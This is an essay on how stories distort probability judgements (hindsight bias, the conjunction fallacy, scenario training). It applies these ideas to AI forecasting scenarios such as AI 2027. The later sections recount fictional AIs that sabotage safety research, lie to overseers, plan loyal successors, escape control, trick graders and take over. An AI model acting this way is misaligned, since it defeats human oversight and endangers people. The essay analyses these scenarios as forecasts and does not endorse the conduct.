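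Relevant events are also much harder to select without an ending. A historian of the Berlin institute can start from its new name in 1964, work backwards, and ignore nearly everything else that happened in the city. Someone looking forward from 1958 could not do this. Even ten forks with two branches each lead to 1,024 possible histories, and the storyteller has to choose a few without knowing which forks will matter. Both factions thought hard about model organisms, money and precedents, but they did not foresee Grüneberg's withdrawal or the worsening political situation in Berlin that made Kaudewitz leave.

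Some of what will matter may not have a name yet. *What did Danto show?* uses a story Charles Darwin told about his own oversight to separate this problem from the fact that the future is undecided. In 1831 Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils. They overlooked the scratched rocks and perched boulders around them, which Darwin later recognised as plain signs of a glacier. The glacier had come and gone long before, so nothing about it was still undecided, but they were not thinking in terms of glaciers. Similarly, when the Berlin institute returned to human genetics in 1994, its researchers used genomic methods that no member of the commission could have put into a story in 1958.

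Finally, an outcome can be explained only if it occurs. Beforehand, a story can at most give the explanation that an outcome *would* have if it came about in a certain way, and predicting the outcome correctly is not enough to confirm the story. Suppose a member of the commission had predicted in 1959 that Warburg's arguments would win over the majority and secure the post for Kaudewitz alone. Kaudewitz did become sole director, but not for the reason predicted.

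## What stories do to judgements of probability

A survivor's account of a naval defeat can easily leave listeners thinking that the fleet never had a chance. Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome raises people's estimates of how likely it was. They have also found that stories about the future can make people overestimate the chance of the events described.

### Knowing how it ended

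In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war that the British began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding northern Bengal. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to the plains. One group of twenty students read only this passage. Four other groups of twenty read it with an added sentence giving the war's outcome, which was different for each group. All the students then estimated, from the information in the passage, how probable each of the four outcomes had been.

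| Possible ending | Estimate by students told no ending (%) | Estimate by students told this ending (%) |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

In Fischhoff's experiment, students judged an ending more probable if they thought it was the real one. The actual ending was a British victory. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, some about a near-riot in Atlanta or patients in therapy. The estimate was higher for the supposedly real ending in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

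The ending also affected which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a version of the experiment with other students, those who believed the British had won rated this sentence's relevance 5.78 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. So even if a storyteller leaves nothing out, the audience may still select which facts matter based on the ending.

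Fischhoff acknowledged that some of the rise could be reasonable. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how well they fought, and may fairly conclude that their chances had been better than the passage suggested. In a second experiment he therefore asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. The ending should not have affected these answers, but the students' estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Students who tried to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending overestimated by 8.7 points.

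Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderately large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect, and Seda's group concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. But psychologists have many other reasons to believe in this tendency, which they call hindsight bias. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 papers that discuss it, with examples from labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses. The failed replications cast more doubt on Fischhoff's materials and the size of the effect than on its existence.

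Mink's claim that looking back cancels contingency is too strong to describe Fischhoff's students. When they estimated the probability of an ending they had been told, only 2.1 percent of their estimates were 100 percent. Most students still thought the war could have ended differently, though they underestimated the chance that it would.

Fischhoff changed only the ending of the passage, so his results show the effect of knowing an outcome, but not whether a story makes the bias worse than a bare list of the same facts would. He suspected that people immediately combine the outcome with what they already know into a coherent whole, which sounds a lot like making a story. He also compared reasoning backwards from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which can hide the places where one might have got lost.

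### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. In their 1983 article, Tversky and Kahneman report average estimates of 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

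These can't both be right. Any year with an invasion and a suspension is a year with a suspension, so

*P*(invasion and suspension) ≤ *P*(suspension).

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events in it. Students made this mistake when they estimated the probability of a flood that would drown more than a thousand people in North America. Their average estimate was 2.2 percent, but it rose to 3.1 percent when the description included a Californian earthquake that caused the flood.

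No individual forecaster committed the fallacy in Istanbul, because each saw only one version of the question. The word "Poland" may also have reminded the second group of a way for relations to break down that the first group had overlooked. In that case the first group's estimate may have been too low, and the story may have led the second group to a better one.

This defence doesn't work for experiments in which people saw both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 undergraduates whether it was more probable that a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men, had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second. For another group, the second option was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, and only 29 percent chose it.

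Mr F.'s age makes his heart attack easier to understand, but Mr G.'s age does not. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people start from the probability of the effect *given* the cause and do not adjust enough for the chance that the cause is absent. This mistake is especially likely with stories, because causal links distinguish a narrative from a chronicle. People can make it without the emotional satisfaction that Velleman describes, since few of the students probably cared much about Mr F.

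A storyteller can make an event seem more probable by adding a motive. In another experiment, students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked the investigation's possible findings by probability. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the possibility included a motive, that he had killed an employee *to stop him talking to the police*, 50 percent did, although he might have killed one for many other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect if it is plausible and people would not have thought of it themselves.

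This seems to be a problem for Currie and Sterelny, who think that coherence with background knowledge supports a historical story. A lawyer who fills in guesses about a crime makes the case more coherent but less probable, because each added detail could be false. Nancy Marie Brown did the same to her story about the Lewis chessmen when she gave Margret the Adroit a supply of walrus ivory and a rich patron. But people can check such details, and the evidence that Icelanders traded ivory from Greenland makes the rest of her story more probable. Coherence supports a story to the extent that its details have independent evidence, and details that only make the story more coherent should reduce confidence in it.

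### Ten likely steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, the last of which is its ending, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it. The probability of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

A reader who stops at any point will judge the next step likely, but the probability of the whole story is only about one in nine. Even if each step had a probability of 0.95, the whole story's would be only 0.6.

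The ending of a story may be much more likely than the story as a whole. Suppose there are twenty routes to the same ending, no two of which can both happen, and each has a probability of 0.04. Then the probability of the ending is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. Someone who predicts one of these routes will probably be right about the ending, even though that route has only a 0.04 probability of happening.

Usually a forecaster has one detailed story and only a vague idea of the other routes. It then helps to ask how likely the ending would be if the story failed at some step. Call this probability *r*. For the ten-step story,

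*P*(ending) = 0.11 + 0.89 × *r*.

Let *r* be the probability that the ending comes about if the story's events do not all happen. If the ending can come about in no other way, *r* is 0 and the ending is as improbable as the story. For a story with a probability of about 0.1, the ending has a probability of about 0.55 if *r* is 0.5, and about 0.91 if *r* is 0.9. The ending is always at least as probable as the story. A robust-process explanation, such as Sterelny's account of the First World War, is in effect an argument that *r* is high.

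People who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to neglect other ways an outcome could happen. According to Tversky and Kahneman, this method favours an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If a plan has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, it fails 89 percent of the time. But it has only a 20 percent chance of failing at the first step, 16 percent at the second and less than 3 percent at the tenth. Someone considering these failures one at a time could dismiss each as unlikely.

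A history supported by good evidence is credible even if the events were improbable beforehand. Before dawn, the survivor's exact sequence of events may have had one chance in a thousand. By evening he had seen each of them happen, so their earlier improbability is no reason to doubt him. The forecaster has no such evidence, so every added step makes the forecast less likely to be true.

### When experts imagine other endings

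If hindsight hides the alternatives to what happened, describing them should help. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow tested this with professional observers of world politics in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). They first compared the experts with one another. Those who were strongly committed to a general law of history, and who liked explanations to settle a question, were more likely to reject the idea that events had nearly gone another way. This is only a correlation. Believing in such laws may make people less open to contingency, or people who dislike unsettled questions may be drawn to them.

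Tetlock and Lebow then ran experiments. In one, experts judged how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been, at successive points, to end peacefully and how likely to end in violence. When the experts considered the violent endings in detail, one kind at a time, those endings seemed more likely and the peaceful one less inevitable. But the two probabilities, which should add up to 100 percent, now added up to well over that. The same thing happened when experts on the rise of the West imagined how other parts of the world might have come out ahead.

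To use invented figures, an expert might first put the chance of peace at 75 percent and of violence at 25. The same expert, asked about particular kinds of violence, might then give 20 percent to a clash at sea, 20 to an invasion of Cuba that stayed local and 15 to a wider war. Violence now has 55 percent, which makes a total of 130 if peace is still at 75. Either peace was less likely than the expert thought or some of the violent endings were. We can't tell which from the total, and nobody knows the true probability of war in October 1962. Imagining the alternatives may have corrected a real bias before going too far, but the experiment can't show where it began to go too far.

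Tetlock found a similar problem with forecasts. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), describes a chapter of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* about scenario exercises, which consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock had experts imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to roughly 100 percent. Afterwards, the average Canada expert's probabilities added up to 158 percent.

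Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 percent, but the resulting forecast might still not be sensible. Suppose an expert first gave the break-up of Canada a probability of 25 percent, then later gave 80 percent to all the versions of a break-up combined and 78 percent to Canada's survival. After the division, the probability of a break-up is 51 percent, about twice the original estimate.

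The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for things that did not happen. This is weaker evidence than the 158 percent total, which is a mistake whatever happened to Canada. Two countries are a very small sample for judging accuracy, and a 51 percent forecast isn't proved wrong when the event doesn't happen.

The exercise did most harm to the experts Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many ideas and were otherwise his better forecasters. Foxes who specialised in the country concerned inflated their probabilities the most, whereas hedgehogs, who relied on one big theory, dismissed the odd scenarios and so avoided the error. Yet according to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes were less prone to hindsight bias. Their readiness to imagine other outcomes may explain both their inflated forecasts and their resistance to hindsight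 bias, although with enough encouragement it would presumably make them overrate alternatives to past events too.

### Forty-five minutes of training

Later evidence is more favourable to scenarios. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) reports a contest in which volunteers forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think of more possible futures and to use decision trees. Probability training taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened.

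The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Among people who worked alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question had these average scores:

- no training: 0.44
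- scenario training: 0.41
- probability training: 0.40

Over the whole year, scenario training did better than no training, and probability training did better still. The benefit of scenario training was small and uneven. In the last week of a question, teams with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of teams with none. The researchers kept only probability training for the second year.

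The result does not contradict Tetlock's earlier one, because the course warned people against the error his experts had made, which was giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. It also warned them against overpredicting change and writing incoherent scenarios. Imagining more futures may have helped, or the warnings may have produced the whole benefit. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one group that imagined futures without the warnings and another that received only the warnings.

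Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining scenarios that describe plausible futures with probabilities that estimate how likely each one is. Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, and objected to them only as the main way of estimating probabilities. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) explains that scenarios are attractive when the past offers no clear parallel, as with the first nuclear weapons. The futurist Herman Kahn said they could provide "ersatz experience". But imagining a future does not ensure that anyone prepares for it. Many reports and war games had described a pandemic before Covid-19, and the United States and other countries still responded badly.

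### How likely the other branches were

The experiments add a practical argument to Beatty's philosophical case for showing the alternatives. An outcome seems less inevitable to people when they are made to think about particular alternatives, whereas telling them to disregard the outcome hardly helps.

The same technique can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the survivor describes five ways the fleet could have won, each with a plausible cause and a vivid scene. His listeners may conclude that the fleet was likely to win, even if all five together had only a 10 percent chance. Beatty's requirement that the alternatives be historically possible rules out a gale when the weather was settled, but it doesn't prevent this mistake, because an alternative can be possible and still very unlikely.

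A branching tree with numbers on it makes the mistake easier to catch. The probabilities at each fork must add up to 1, so a historian who raises the chance that the deputy would wait must lower the chance that he would attack. Prose doesn't force this adjustment, so the survivor can say that the deputy might well have waited, and a page later that an order to attack was only to be expected. Few listeners will notice that these probabilities add up to more than 100 percent. This is a reason to doubt that stories are especially good at representing contingency, if that includes how probable the alternatives were. A storyteller can fix the problem by giving rough odds at the important forks, though this weakens the story somewhat.

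## What this implies for scenarios of AI development

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a well-known story about the future of AI. It describes month by month how an American company builds AI far more capable than people, and how a committee then has to decide whether to stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Scott Alexander, a blogger, turned his co-authors' material into a readable story.

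### One vote, two endings

The fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each AI system it builds to help develop the next. By early 2026, a system named Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals a copy in February. By September the company has Agent-4. Each copy is a better AI researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies together make the company's progress about fifty times faster.

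But Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning training has given it goals its makers did not intend. Its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it plans to build a successor loyal to it instead of the company. An older system that monitors Agent-4 finds that it does some safety research better when random noise disrupts its network, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In October an insider leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

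The story splits here. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes superficial fixes, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of politicians and generals. In 2029 it and its Chinese counterpart arrange a peace treaty under which a single new AI replaces them both. The new AI serves the goals of both its predecessors and eventually kills almost everyone.

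In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 have been using to communicate. Once separated, the copies tell contradictory lies about their research, and the company shuts them down. It then builds weaker systems that reason in English, so that people can read their thoughts. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President makes rival American companies sell it most of their computing power. By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human experts in every field, which, unlike Agent-4, shares its makers' goals. The United States and China make peace, and people stay in control, though in practice control rests mostly with the few people on the committee.

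The race ending of AI 2027 contains a narrative sentence of the kind Danto described. It describes December 2027 as, in retrospect, probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Beatty's account requires a point like this, after which the alternatives are no longer available, and a general warning about AI would not include one.

### Why the authors wrote a story

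Kokotajlo had published a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. In an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo explains that he had meant to continue until AI matched people at everything, but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that someone who missed the date on the 2021 post could take it for a garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so his praise is not independent. But the post did correctly predict export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though *AI 2027* concedes that the post got many other things wrong.

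The authors wrote the new scenario forwards from the present, asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and began again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and got comments from more than a hundred people. Their stated goal was accurate prediction, though they compare the task to predicting the course of a third world war. They also thought describing the whole sequence would make them notice connections they would otherwise miss, and that concrete predictions would let people check years later who had been right.

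They wrote the slowdown ending differently. After finishing the race ending, which had seemed most plausible to them, they went back to October 2027 and worked out the most likely way for people to stay in control from there. So they chose the slowdown ending partly for its outcome, unlike the race ending, and readers who see the two side by side can easily miss this difference.

### How the story has fared

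People can check a scenario's predictions as their dates pass. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue had kept up, reaching about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on a test of fixing software faults had fallen behind, with the best system reaching 74.5 percent by mid-2025 against a predicted 85. The overall figure depends on the method. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually gives 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, so Kokotajlo and Lifland averaged by category.

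The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was much further behind the forecast. A reader commented that the forecast for 2027 relies heavily on this speed-up. The AI Futures Project replied that its original estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because nobody had yet published a careful trial. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, later ran one and found that AI tools slowed down the programmers it tested. The project therefore put the speed-up in late 2025 at about the level it had originally estimated for the start of the year. The speed-up had still grown over the year, so the project thought the grade was arguably too harsh.

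The most recent grades are higher. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace, depending on what one counts. Some of the rise may come from changes in the grading method, because the project dropped several older predictions and began to estimate the research speed-up separately for public and internal systems. The research speed-up still lags well behind most other measures.

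The chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was largely wrong. In it, China's leaders start merging the country's AI companies into one project. The authors haven't heard of this happening and think they would have if it had. They were nearly right about how far China trails, predicting six months when the measured gap is about seven.

The project also forecasts without a story. It tries to date the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than do without it. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that AI now makes programmers at these companies twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. Counting the gain as the speed-up minus 1, it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

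log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months.

That puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, the coder would arrive in late 2027. Slowing the story to 75 percent of its pace gives mid-2027, and slowing it to 60 percent gives early 2028. Kokotajlo takes some confidence from this agreement, but the same few people chose the numbers for each method. They also disagree about how much AI already speeds up programmers. METR's figures range from 1.04 to 1.2 times, while an April survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4 times.

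We can learn little about the turning points in *AI 2027* from the grades its predictions have received so far. The scenario bases its chapters for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Readers have therefore been able to check trends, which seldom depend on one person's decision. Nobody can yet check the events the scenario describes for October 2027.

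A slower pace would change the story as well as delay it. The vote takes place 30 months after publication. At 75 percent of the pace, it would take place after 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 months, in August 2028, three months before a presidential election. A president in the middle of a campaign might appoint a different committee, or listen more to voters who want AI stopped, so the vote may well go differently. A test score, by contrast, can mean much the same thing even if it arrives nine months late.

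### Futures without a main path

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* instead has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI that does AI research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each scenario begins with a list of its assumptions. The Centre drew on structured feedback from outside experts and informal contact with other scenario writers, including the team behind *AI 2027*, so the two projects are not entirely independent.

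In the "Plateau" scenario, AI companies run short of good data, and their systems learn to trick the software that grades them. In 2027 the leading company bets on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the result is disappointing, investors panic, and AI becomes a useful, widely available tool. In the other, the training run succeeds. A second company soon builds a system that is just as capable and releases it for anyone to download, with safeguards against misuse. When researchers remove the safeguards, criminals use the system to attack businesses and local governments.

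The fork in *AI 2027* is a vote, while the fork in "Plateau" is whether a training run works, which nobody decides. The company's data, design and computing power may more or less determine the result before the run starts, even though nobody knows it yet. On Beatty's view, the run would then hardly count as a turning point, because the other outcome would seem possible only to people who didn't know the result. The later decision to publish the system is a better candidate.

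Not knowing which ending will happen is still a good reason to plan for both. But the Centre chose its scenarios partly to be varied and thought-provoking, so there is no reason to treat the ten endings as equally likely. Events so far are already evidence against "Plateau", in which AI's capabilities level off further by late 2026. According to the August grades, progress was more than half as fast as in Kokotajlo's story, where AI advances much faster than in "Plateau".

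In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", also published in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from how earlier technologies spread rather than telling a story. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually too, since organisations must learn to use each new capability safely, however quickly laboratories produce it.

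If they are right, it makes little difference which company leads or how a committee votes, so their argument resembles a robust-process explanation of a future event. It is most convincing where many organisations have to change. The early events in *AI 2027* depend on one company changing how it does its own research, and the history of factories is weaker evidence about that.

A general argument about technology can also leave out differences between societies. Researchers in Turku, Finland, have used the history of atomic technology to argue in a preprint that scenarios of AI need scenarios of society to go with them. Nuclear power shows why this is plausible. The physics was the same in Austria and France, but in 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 percent to 49.5 not to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, while France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors.

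The record of *AI 2027* gives the argument some support. The AI Futures Project thinks its biggest error was its prediction of how prominent AI would become as a public issue, and the Chinese project that it predicted, which has not appeared, would also have been a political event. The group suspects that it chose a poor survey question, since AI seems to be on people's minds more than it was a year ago. But if its political forecasts are worse than its technological ones, that is a serious weakness in a story whose outcome depends on a vote.

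### Which events decide the ending

The two branches begin with the same ten people voting 6–4 in opposite directions, so they differ by two people's votes. Sterelny's remarks about institutions that let a few people steer large events apply here. The discovery of Agent-4 is another turning point, because without it the committee would have had nothing to vote on. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that they find it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4.

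| Event | What else could happen | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors catch Agent-4 | Its sabotage goes unnoticed | How hard the company looks and how well Agent-4 hides |
| An insider leaks the memo | The public hears nothing | One person's decision |
| The committee votes | Two members change sides | The members' judgement and the pressure on them |
| A new training method works (slowdown only) | It only seems to work | How such systems learn |

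The endings also make the vote look more decisive than the authors have reason to think it is. Nearly everyone dies in one branch, and people stay in control in the other, as if the vote changed the chance of disaster from 1 to 0. But the authors wrote the slowdown branch to show how people could keep control, and never suggested that a vote to slow down would guarantee it. Suppose that people lose control with probability 0.9 if the committee votes to continue and 0.7 if it votes to slow down. Voting to slow down then lowers the risk by 0.2, a reduction well worth having, but people would still probably lose control.

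The alternatives in the table are open for different reasons. Committee members can change their minds, and the insider can keep quiet. But whether a training method can give an AI the right goals probably doesn't depend on anyone's choice. If no method within reach could do this, slowing down for three months would not create one. The committee could still vote to slow down, but the ending that follows in the story would not be historically possible.

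### Whether the slowdown was possible

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a personal opinion of the scenario, not the institute's. The researcher admires the scenario and thinks its race ending is broadly right, but thinks the slowdown ending is unrealistic because it needs "wildly optimistic miracles".

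In some of the objections, the commentator argues that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, known that a committee might shut it down, and arranged beforehand to escape from the company's computers. If that is right, the vote comes too late to be a turning point, because the alternative is no longer possible. *AI 2027* considers an escape but judges it less likely, on the grounds that the AI would risk discovery for little benefit. It also lists reasons why this judgment might be wrong, so the two sides disagree more about when the alternative stopped being possible than about whether it ever was.

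Other objections concern how people would behave. The commentator expects political leaders to treat a misaligned AI like a difficult employee who needs better supervision, and to miss that it may be a fundamentally different kind of mind. If either the United States or China went back to weaker systems, the other would overtake it. If both paused, people determined to continue would move their projects to other countries. The commentator also doubts that the American election would be as orderly as it is in the slowdown ending.

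These are mostly claims that something is unlikely, not that it is impossible. Leaders sometimes listen to frightening advice, and rival powers have signed arms treaties. Each step of the slowdown could pass Beatty's test even if the whole series were very improbable. The commentator seems to accept this, describing the ending as an exercise in hope and calling such exercises good as long as writers label them. The word "miracle" fits the technical steps better. If Agent-4 was bound to escape before October, or if the new training method could not work, political luck would not help.

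Evidence could settle parts of this dispute before the end of 2027. Researchers can test whether current systems try to escape when they expect people to shut them down. The way companies respond to warning signs in their own products gives some indication of how OpenBrain would respond. It is much harder to find out whether a training method works on systems more capable than any that exist, and the commentator and the authors also have the least evidence on this question.

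### Other routes to the same endings

If the story's disaster depended on one company's lead and one committee's vote, readers could dismiss it by supposing that either had been different. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the lead, giving OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, because by early 2026 no American company seemed to be far ahead. It also reconsiders whether OpenBrain would shut Agent-4 down.

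The MIRI commentator changes much more. In this version, several laboratories stay level with each other, China is more impressive and possibly ahead, a blockade of Taiwan disrupts the chip supply, and the AIs escape. Events happen somewhat later, but people still lose control.

This suggests that both sides think a robust process leads to the race ending, and that the committee's vote is one way it could happen. But the commentary is not independent evidence of robustness, because it shares the story's main assumptions. In both versions, AI greatly speeds up AI research, training leaves capable systems with the wrong goals, and competition keeps anyone from stopping for long. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute events in the story well before October 2027. They could accept everything said about how the committee votes and still think that no such committee will face this choice. The Centre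 for Future Generations, by contrast, builds the possibility of slower progress into its scenarios.

The slowdown ending needs a great deal to go right in under a year, but it is only one route to a good outcome. People could also avoid the race by building superintelligence much later. The MIRI commentator thinks it plausible, though unlikely, that people will reach 2050 without handing the planet over to AI, and expects things to go well if they do. The slowdown ending therefore doesn't show that safety depends on a series of lucky events.

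The commentator also explains why the story moves too fast. Repeatedly asking for the most likely next step produces a sequence in which nothing unusual happens to slow things down. In reality there will be wars, scandals, tariffs on chips or other surprises. Adding two or three of them would make the story more typical of history but less likely to come true as written. The commentator predicted that readers would look back and find the scenario too fast, and both sets of grades so far support this prediction.

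### Trying out a plan in a story

A scenario can expose gaps in a proposal, whatever its value as a prediction. Advocates of "scenario scrutiny" ask anyone with a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes things better, and to notice where the story stops being plausible. The slowdown ending shows that the policy "stop using a dangerous system" needs further measures, which a list of recommendations could easily have omitted. OpenBrain's replacement for Agent-4 speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and the Chinese rival is catching up. The story therefore needed a way to keep OpenBrain ahead, so it gives the company the computing power of its American competitors, raising its share of the world's total from 20 percent to 50 percent. This puts enormous power in a few hands, so the story also had to include rules for the committee.

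Currie and Sterelny found a similar gap by putting the stages of human cooperation in order. In both cases, the story shows that the plan needs a solution, but doesn't prove that the story's solution would work.

A set of scenarios can also test a policy by showing how it fares in different endings. European governments in the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario favour AI systems that anyone can download, partly because public services can then use AI without sending sensitive data abroad. This policy does well in the ending where progress stalls and badly in the ending where criminals get hold of a much more capable system. A government that read both might keep the policy but limit how capable downloadable systems may be, or strengthen its defences first. It could see the problem without knowing which ending was more likely, but it would need at least a rough idea of the likelihood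 to decide how much to spend on it.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, applied the method to its own proposals in *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced a podcast interview with Kokotajlo that month, also introduce the plan as a proposal.

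One reader replied to AI Futures Project that the plan seems to assume political leaders will share the outlook of AI safety researchers by 2028. They would have to see AI and competition with China as one problem, when most politicians treat them as two. The reader also asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular the companies are and how strong the political motives would be. These useful objections were easier to raise because the plan specifies who does what and when.

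So much detail creates false precision. In AI 2027, the vote is 6–4, and the Vice President leads the polls by five points in September 2028. Nobody could forecast such things, and AI 2027 does not claim to. One footnote, for instance, describes the terms of a government contract as a low-confidence guess, made specific for the sake of concreteness, but readers may not look at the footnotes. The predicted score of 85 percent on the software test was more usefully precise, because it came from a trend and people could check it within months.

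The title caused a similar misunderstanding. In November 2025 the authors added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI that matches people at everything, and that their median dates were later. The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose someone gives such an AI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 18 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029 and 9 percent in 2030, with the rest later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50 percent, and there is a 77 percent chance that the AI will not have arrived by the end of 2027. A story needs one date, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice, but readers will tend to remember it as the forecast.

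Lifland was in much this position. In the story, an AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, but his median for that milestone was 2030. In the August update, his colleague Brendan Halstead gave an automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The two probabilities show the authors' uncertainty far better than the story does, but they don't help anyone decide what to do when an automated coder arrives.

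### When decision-makers read the story

People who may later sit on a real oversight committee can read about the fictional one in *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, which also attracted a lot of attention among AI researchers and in the press. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate on 30 September 2026. The scenario reached decision-makers, but neither fact shows that it changed a decision, and Kokotajlo might have testified without it.

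The scenario could influence officials in opposite directions. An official who believes the race ending may want to slow down, as the authors hope. Another may notice mainly that China is two months behind and conclude that America must hurry. Some critics fear that scenarios like this one are self-fulfilling because they present a race as the natural course of events. Something somewhat similar happened when German geneticists gave in to molecular biology after its supporters had made its victory seem inevitable. The MIRI commentator takes the worry seriously and agrees that nobody should assume a race is unavoidable, but thinks forecasters should say what they believe and that people are more likely to give up racing if everyone understands why it is dangerous.

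A second branch should help, since people find an outcome less inevitable when they think about specific alternatives. The slowdown ending at least depicts a committee that says no. It would help more if readers thought it realistic, and an alternative that needs miracles may persuade them that the race cannot be stopped. AI Futures Project seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, because its *AI 2040* is a whole scenario about a course of action it would recommend.

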